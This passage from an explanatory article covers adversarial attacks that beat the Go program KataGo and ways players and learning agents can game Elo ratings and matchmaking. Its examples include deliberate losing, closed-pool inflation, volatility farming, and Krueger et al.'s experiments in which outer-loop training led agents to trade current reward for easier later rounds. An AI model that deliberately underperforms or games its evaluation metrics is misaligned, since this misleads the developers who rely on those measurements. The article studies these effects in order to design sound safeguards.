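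League training might produce agents that are harder to exploit, and both research teams name AlphaStar's approach as a promising alternative. Neither tested it in Go, so these results don't show how exploitable a league-trained agent would be. The newest KataGo network they attacked dates from May 2024, and later ones may be harder to beat.

### What a rating is meant to measure

Ratings summarise results against a pool of opponents, and arguably they were meant only to predict results against similar opponents, not to describe the worst case. By that standard, KataGo's rating did well for years. Many people used the program after its release in 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did.

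The objection is weaker when opponents can learn from one another. A Go expert on the research team studied the adversary's games and learned to carry out the ring attack without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against a leading KataGo bot on the same public server. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people have since used the attack against several Go programs.

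Once a strategy for beating an agent becomes public, the agent faces a different pool of opponents from the one that produced its rating. The pool also changes inside a league when an exploiter finds a weakness and the league adds a frozen copy of that exploiter. To know how an agent will fare after such a change, developers have to measure its worst results separately from its rating.

### Measuring the worst case

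The simplest measure is the agent's lowest win rate in the payoff matrix, which takes little extra work to compute but covers only known opponents. After nine rounds of defence, a new adversary beat KataGo in 81% of games, which KataGo's results against the eight earlier adversaries did not predict.

In best-response testing, the developers freeze the agent and train a new opponent from outside the pool solely to beat it. This gives an estimate of the agent's exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could win against it than it would if both sides played perfectly. If players swap colours, perfect play gives each side a 50% win rate. The adversary's 97.3% win rate therefore shows that KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits was at least 47 percentage points, out of a possible 50.

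Researchers can calculate exploitability exactly only in small games. Go, with about 10^172 possible positions, is too large, so they train an adversary against the agent, and its results give a lower limit on the agent's exploitability. If the adversary wins often, the agent certainly has a weakness, but a loss may mean either that the agent is robust or that the adversary has not learned well enough.

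In the nine-round experiment, failed attacks could make KataGo look more robust than it was. The adversary that won 81% of games at 512 visits stopped improving and won only 4% at 4,096 visits. Testing with only that adversary might have suggested that more search made KataGo safe, but the last adversary in the series won 42% of games even at 65,536 visits. The last adversary also beat three earlier versions of KataGo that had seemed robust because the adversaries trained against them had performed poorly.

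Best-response testing also takes much more computation than rating an agent. OpenAI Five's rating system used 750 games per version, while the strongest ring adversary needed about a million training games. Training it took roughly 2,200 days of computing on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. A less-trained version that used 7.6% of KataGo's training computation won 94% of games at 4,096 visits. The passing attack took only 0.13%, but it worked only against KataGo with little or no search.

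A trained adversary's win rate is only a lower limit on how often an agent can be beaten, so it is more informative when testers also report how much training the adversary needed. Tseng and colleagues use this amount of training as one of their definitions of robustness. By that definition, the first defence helped. Extrapolating from their training results, Wang and colleagues roughly estimate that an adversary would need about 10,000 V100 days of training to reach a 90% win rate against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits. About 1,200 V100 days had been enough to reach 94% against the original KataGo.

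## How players and learning systems can gain from rating and matchmaking rules

KataGo's adversaries exploited how their opponent played, but players can also exploit the system that rates them, gaining points or easier opponents without playing better. People have done this in programming contests and online games, and probably in chess. A learning system could do it too, although ordinary league training does little to reward it.

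### Where extra rating points come from

Elo changes a rating by K(S − E) after each game, where S is the actual score and E is the score that the ratings predict. If the player's true average score against that opponent is p, the average change per game is

K(p − E)

When the ratings predict correctly, the player's true expected score p equals the predicted score E, and the player should expect to gain no points against any opponent. The more likely a win is, the fewer points it earns, so choosing beginners over champions doesn't help. With a fixed K, a player who isn't improving can therefore expect to gain points only from opponents for whom E is too low.

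Suppose two players are equally good, but one has a rating 200 points too high. With K = 32, the other player's expected score is 0.24 but its true average is 0.5, so at first it gains an average of 32 × 0.26 = 8.3 points per game. The overrated player loses the same amount. The gain ends after about 100 points, when the two ratings meet. To gain more, the player needs new overrated opponents, or one whose rating never falls.

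E can be wrong when a newcomer's starting rating is a guess, as the opponents' ratings were in Elo-Evolve, or when a rating is out of date. An agent that has improved since its last rated game takes points from its opponents until its rating catches up.

Cycles cause errors that more games do not remove. In the imaginary league, Elo predicts that the new main agent has a 55% chance against both the old copy and the exploiter, but the agent's true win rates are 80% and 30%. On average, it gains 8 points per game against the old copy and loses 8 against the exploiter. If it could decline to play the exploiter, it would keep the gains without the losses. Extra copies of one player create similar errors by shifting everyone else's ratings.

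Ratings in a closed pool, whose members never play outsiders, can predict results within the pool accurately and still be meaningless outside it. Some systems let K depend on past results. Gains and losses then no longer have to balance, because a player may be able to lose when K is small and win when K is large.

### A closed pool in a prison

The best-known chess case is that of Claude Bloodgood, who played thousands of games against other prisoners while serving a life sentence in Virginia. *Killer Bloodgood*, a post on the US Chess forum, lists his annual United States Chess Federation (USCF) ratings as 2,234 in 1994, 2,573 in 1995 and 2,712 in 1996. By then he was one of the highest-rated players in the country, but the federation did not invite him to the US Championship.

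Bloodgood's critics alleged that he arranged for new prisoners to win rated games against others who lost on purpose, then beat the newcomers himself once their ratings were inflated. He denied it, saying that he had played the only opponents available to him and that the rating system was at fault.

Opponents with inflated ratings would certainly have helped Bloodgood, whose rating rose 478 points between 1994 and 1996. With K = 32, a player gains 2.9 points for beating someone rated 400 points lower, but less than 0.06 for beating someone rated 1,100 points lower. At a constant gap, a 478-point rise would take about 165 straight wins in the first case and over 8,000 in the second.

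His rating could also have become far too high without any cheating. Suppose he really did beat the average prisoner in 98% of games, which corresponds to a rating gap of 676 points. If the prisoners' starting ratings put their average at 1,900 when it should have been 1,400, his rating would settle at 2,576 instead of 2,076. Every prediction for games within the prison would still be right, so the results of those games could not have exposed the error.

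The federation was also dealing with a related abuse of rating floors, levels below which a player's rating could not fall. USCF's *Proceedings of the 0296 Policy Board Meeting* (1996) describes matches and "private" round robins in which players at their floors supplied rating points to particular people.

Suppose a player's strength has declined to 1,500 but a floor holds their rating at 1,800. An opponent whose rating and strength are both 1,700 is expected to score 0.36 per game but actually averages 0.76, so the opponent gains 12.8 points per game at first and can keep gaining until their rating reaches 2,000. Without the floor, the weaker player's rating would fall as fast as the opponent's rose, and the gain would stop at about 1,850. Because the floor keeps the weaker player's rating at 1,800, other opponents can also gain points from them in the same way.

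The board removed rating floors below 1,400 and temporarily ruled that nobody could gain points in a match or round robin from a player at their floor. According to Lieberman (1996), in *USCF Policy Board and Board of Delegates Meetings*, the delegates rescinded that rule in August, after six months, and lowered the floors by 100 points. They also barred prison members' ratings from counting for "Top 50" lists and invitations.

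The Ratings Committee had also proposed a rule for prisoners who later became regular members. Its motion, listed in the agenda for that meeting (USCF, 1996), was to treat their ratings as if they were based on a single game, so that later results against outsiders would quickly outweigh the prison rating. This addresses the problem better than a ban from lists does, because the error is in how the two pools' ratings are linked.

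Lieberman also reports a decision that might stop the formula for new players' provisional ratings from rewarding a loss. A loss can help under a simple formula that averages the opponent's rating plus 400 for each win and the opponent's rating minus 400 for each loss. Someone who beats four players rated 1,000 gets a rating of 1,400. If they then lose to a player rated 2,400, that game counts as 2,000 and their rating rises to 1,520.

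The federation's Ratings Committee later redesigned the whole calculation. The new version rates each event twice, and the second pass uses the opponents' ratings from the first. If an opponent turns out to be much better than their old rating suggested, losing to them lowers a player's rating by less. The redesign also gives bonus points for unusually strong results, but only in events of at least four rounds where the player meets nobody more than once. This prevents two friends from collecting bonuses by playing each other repeatedly.

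A league can recreate the floor problem if its developers hold the ratings of reference players fixed. If a fixed rating is too high, losses won't correct it, and every agent that plays that reference player will gain from the mistake.

### Losing to meet weaker opponents

When a system matches players by rating, a player can lose games deliberately to get easier opponents later. MTG Arena Zone, a fan site for the online card game Magic: The Gathering Arena, reports that players have long known that conceding many games leads to weaker opponents. This evidence is thin because it comes from players' experience rather than a controlled test, but the effect is what one would expect from rating-based matchmaking.

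Losing on purpose to lower a rating may not help a player win more games overall. If every opponent has the same rating as the player, E is always 0.5, and with K = 32 each win adds 16 points and each loss removes 16. A player who loses on purpose and then climbs back to their old rating has therefore won exactly half their games over the full cycle, just as they would have done by playing honestly.

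For example, a player who concedes 25 games loses 400 rating points. If they then try to win, their win rate starts at 91% and falls as their rating recovers. They need about 50 games to get back to within 50 points of their old rating, and they win about 36 of them. That is 72% of the games they try to win, but 48% of all 75 games.

Losing on purpose benefits a player when the losses take less time or count for less than the easier games that follow. A concession may take seconds while a real game takes half an hour, or a site may give prizes for wins and no penalty for losses. A learning system can benefit in the same way. If someone judges an agent only by its latest 50 games, the 25 deliberate losses before them don't count against it.

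The Magic site also describes a player rated 5,032, when the median should be about 1,500. By the site's estimate, such a player should lose to an average one about once in 100 million games. A player with a high enough win rate can keep rising without limit, according to the site. By the expected-gain formula, this can happen only if E stays below the player's true average however high the rating goes, so the system's predictions must be badly wrong at the top of the scale.

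### Farming volatility

*An Elo-like System for Massive Multiplayer Competitions* (Ebtekar and Liu, 2021) describes a different exploit in two rating systems, Glicko-2 and the one used by the programming contest site Topcoder. Both systems track each player's volatility, which measures how erratic their results are, and make larger rating changes for players with high volatility.

Larger rating changes for players with erratic records make sense if an erratic record means that the rating is a poor guide, but they also give players a reason to make their records erratic. A player can alternate between very good and very bad results until their volatility is high, then play as well as possible. They lose points for the bad results, but the larger multiplier on the later good results more than makes up for the loss. Ebtekar and Liu report that players discovered this kind of exploit in Topcoder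 contests and the mobile game Pokémon Go.

Ebtekar, writing as EbTech (2021), estimated in *We broke Topcoder ratings* how much a player could gain by losing on purpose. He applied Topcoder's formula to the contest record of tourist, a leading programmer, whose rating ended at 3,284 with his real results. The simulation then left tourist's first 45 contests unchanged but put him last in any of the next 45 where his rating was above 2,975. After 15 more contests at full strength, his rating was 3,807, 523 points higher than with his real results.

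Part of this gain probably depends on how dominant tourist was. A larger multiplier speeds up a rise that the results already justify, but K(p − E) is still zero when the prediction is right. A player who nearly always wins keeps beating the prediction even at a very high rating. An average player would return to their true level faster but should not expect to stay far above it.

Such a player can still benefit from larger random swings. For someone playing evenly matched opponents at K = 32, the rating varies around its correct value with a standard deviation of about 53 points. If volatility raised the effective K to 128, the standard deviation would rise to about 110 points. Anyone who stopped playing after a lucky run could then keep a much higher rating. The chess site Lichess had trouble with such "peaksitters" on its leaderboards, so it began requiring a lower rating uncertainty for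 a place on them. Uncertainty grows while a player is inactive, so peaksitters soon drop off.

Ebtekar and Liu designed their own system, Elo-MMR, so that a better result never lowers a rating. It first estimates how well the player performed in each contest by finding the level at which their expected rank would equal their actual rank. It then combines these performances into a rating. Leaving aside the pull of the starting rating, and with the same scale for every contest, the rating s is the point where

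sum of wₖ × tanh(c(s − pₖ)) = 0

Here pₖ is the performance in contest k, wₖ is the weight of that contest and c is a positive constant. Tanh increases from −1 to 1. Raising any pₖ makes the sum smaller, so s has to rise to bring it back to zero. Older contests lose weight over time at a rate that does not depend on the player's results, so a bad performance lowers the rating without giving later contests extra weight.

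Elo-MMR still makes larger corrections for erratic players. Because tanh levels off, a performance far from the current rating does little to limit further changes. An erratic player has many such performances, so a new result moves their rating more easily. But a better result in any of those contests would still have given the player a higher rating. The exploit in Glicko-2 and Topcoder therefore came from the way they responded to erratic results, and a system can respond to such results without allowing the exploit.

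Plain Elo also passes this test if the player's opponents and their ratings stay the same. A loss lowers the player's rating, so later wins earn more points, but the extra points never make up for the whole loss unless K exceeds about 695, far above the usual values. Volatility farming therefore poses little risk to leagues that use plain Elo.

Ebtekar and Liu's theorem has the same restriction. It compares two histories in which the player enters the same contests and everyone else has the same ratings and relative results. It does not cover losing on purpose to get weaker opponents, because that changes the opponents. It also does not cover the scheme Bloodgood's critics described, in which some players lost on purpose to raise other people's ratings.

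### When a trained agent would do the same

People lose on purpose to get easier games later. Ordinary league training updates an agent on one game at a time, so a deliberate loss earns no credit for the easier games that follow. For the same reason, subtracting the expected score from the reward does not encourage the agent to lose on purpose.

A reward that covers many games can give that credit, and so can an outer loop that selects agents by their results over a longer period. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether an outer loop could have this effect. The paper studies learning systems that change the data they will meet later, such as a news recommender that makes its users more predictable. It calls an incentive hidden if the incentive exists but the learner behaves as though it did not. Changing the training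 method can reveal a hidden incentive, even if the reward stays the same.

In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward depends on both moves:

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but loses a full point in the next. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 points per round, and one that always defects averages −1/2. Krueger and colleagues trained the agents to care only about the current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect. Cooperating is like deliberately losing a league match, since the agent gives up reward now to make the next round easier.

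Agents trained by an ordinary policy gradient method almost always defected, as intended. They often learned to cooperate when population-based training was added as an outer loop. This loop ranked agents by their reward in the last round before the comparison and replaced the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Larger populations and more frequent replacement made cooperation more common. A large population is more likely to contain a few agents that happen to cooperate, and the outer loop then copies them.

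Krueger and colleagues found the same pattern in a task where the learner predicted two random numbers. Both averaged zero, so the best prediction in any single round was zero for each. But a high prediction for one number made the other less variable in the next round, which reduced later errors. Agents given ordinary training did not exploit this effect, while agents trained with the outer loop often did.

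They suggest that the outer loop finds these strategies in two ways. It can reward behaviour that increases reward over a longer period than a single update covers. It can also favour cooperators through a correlation, because an agent that cooperates now probably cooperated in the previous round too, so cooperators tend to have good rewards even when the loop measures only one round. To separate the two explanations, they tried a different outer loop that maximised total reward over a set number of rounds. It produced cooperation only when that number was greater than one.

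The correlation can lead agents to cooperate when they shouldn't, even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also trained agents by Q-learning, which estimates the average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher estimate. In three runs out of five, the agents kept cooperating 80–90% of the time, although they too were supposed to consider only the current reward. When such an agent switches to defecting, it earns 1/2 once and then −1/2 in each following round. Its estimate for defecting soon drops, and it goes back to cooperating.

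Ordinary training doesn't always provide the protection described above. The protection holds for policy gradient methods that compare actions within a game, but an agent that learned average rewards for whole strategies could confuse a strategy's effect with that of the opponents it usually meets while using it.

These experiments are much simpler than a league. In the prisoner's dilemma, each policy was a single number, so a small random change could turn a defector into a cooperator. A large network would have to lose at the right times and play well at others. To do that, it would need memory that lasts between games or some other information about when to lose, such as its own rating. If it instead threw a fixed share of its games, rating-based matchmaking would give it weaker opponents and leave its win rate at about 50%.

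The capture-the-flag project's outer loop compared agents by Elo, which falls when an agent loses deliberately. An outer loop that compared recent win rates would be more vulnerable to this tactic. In the example with 25 concessions, it would prefer an agent that had won 72% of its last 50 games to an equally strong agent that had played honestly and won 50%.

### Moving learners between environments

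Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, trains several learners in parallel copies of the environment and moves each learner to a different copy after every step. A learner that cooperates then improves the next round for the learner that replaces it. Because the outer loop compares learners with one another, helping a rival brings no advantage.

Context swapping reduced the unwanted behaviour to near the level seen in ordinary training in both tests. The main exception was a population of ten learners with an outer-loop step after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

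It did not work in a more complicated simulation of a news recommender, in which showing an article increased users' interest in its topic and affected which users stayed. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate but also changed the users faster. The faster change appeared only in recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, so a test on weak learners could miss the problem. Among less accurate recommenders, population-based training was associated with less change than ordinary training.

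A league could try something similar by using one agent's results to choose the next agent's opponents. An agent that threw games would then make a rival's opponents easier. But the method assumes that the copies of the environment do not affect one another. Agents in a league share opponents and a rating pool, so the agent that threw games might still benefit. Running separate leagues would avoid this but would take much more compute.

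### Mistakes that need no strategy

An agent can also benefit from the rules without tending to exploit them. Under f_hard, it rarely meets the players it used to beat, so forgetting how to beat them can go unnoticed, just as a lucky early win rate can go uncorrected.

Suppose a league has 500 past players. The agent beats 499 of them 90% of the time and the last one 98% of the time. With p = 2 in f_hard, that last player appears about once in 12,500 games. If the agent's true win rate against it drops to 40%, an accurate estimate would give it nearly 7% of the games. But the two play so rarely that the drop is unlikely to be detected, and the agent's recorded win rate stays high.

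Developers can update old win-rate estimates by running separate evaluation games, but playing 20 games against each of the 500 players takes 10,000 games. Twenty games are enough to detect a fall in win rate from 98% to 40%, since the agent would win about 8 games instead of nearly all 20, but they are often too few to detect a fall to 90%. Developers also have to repeat the evaluation as the agent changes, or the new estimates will go out of date too.

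Agents can also gain rating through luck. If 30 equally strong agents have ratings that vary by chance with a standard deviation of 53 points, the highest rating will on average be about 110 points too high. An outer loop that copies the top-rated agent will then copy the luckiest one. If the agents really are equal, this leaves the population's strength unchanged but reduces its variety by overwriting other policies.

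### Safeguards and what they cost

Fixed anchor opponents stop a closed pool from drifting away from its original scale. They work only if their own ratings are right, for the same reason that rating floors caused trouble in chess. Using several anchors limits the effect of one wrong rating. If one of ten anchors is rated 100 points too high and an agent plays them all equally often, the agent's rating rises by only about 10 points when the games are fairly even. Playing the anchors against one another also helps to expose a wrong rating, but this is useful only if the developers are willing to change it.

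Held-out evaluation uses opponents that play no part in training or matchmaking. An agent can't affect which of them it meets and hasn't had a chance to adapt to them. This protection weakens once developers use the results to choose between agents. Suppose they give 30 equally strong agents 100 games each against evenly matched test opponents and keep the best. The winner will typically score about 60%, although its true win rate is 50%. Fresh games for the chosen agent will correct that figure. But if selection continues for long, the agents will gradually adapt to the test opponents, and the developers will need new opponents.

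When a central program chooses the opponents, an agent cannot decline a bad match-up. The agent can still influence the choice through its results if the program uses its rating or win rates. Only a schedule that ignores results removes that influence completely, but such a schedule includes many games from which the agent learns little.

Developers can mostly avoid this problem by using different rules for training and for selection. In training, where each update covers one game, the league can keep choosing opponents by past results. When developers decide which agents to keep, every candidate should play the same opponents the same number of times, so that no candidate can get easier games in the comparison by losing on purpose in training.
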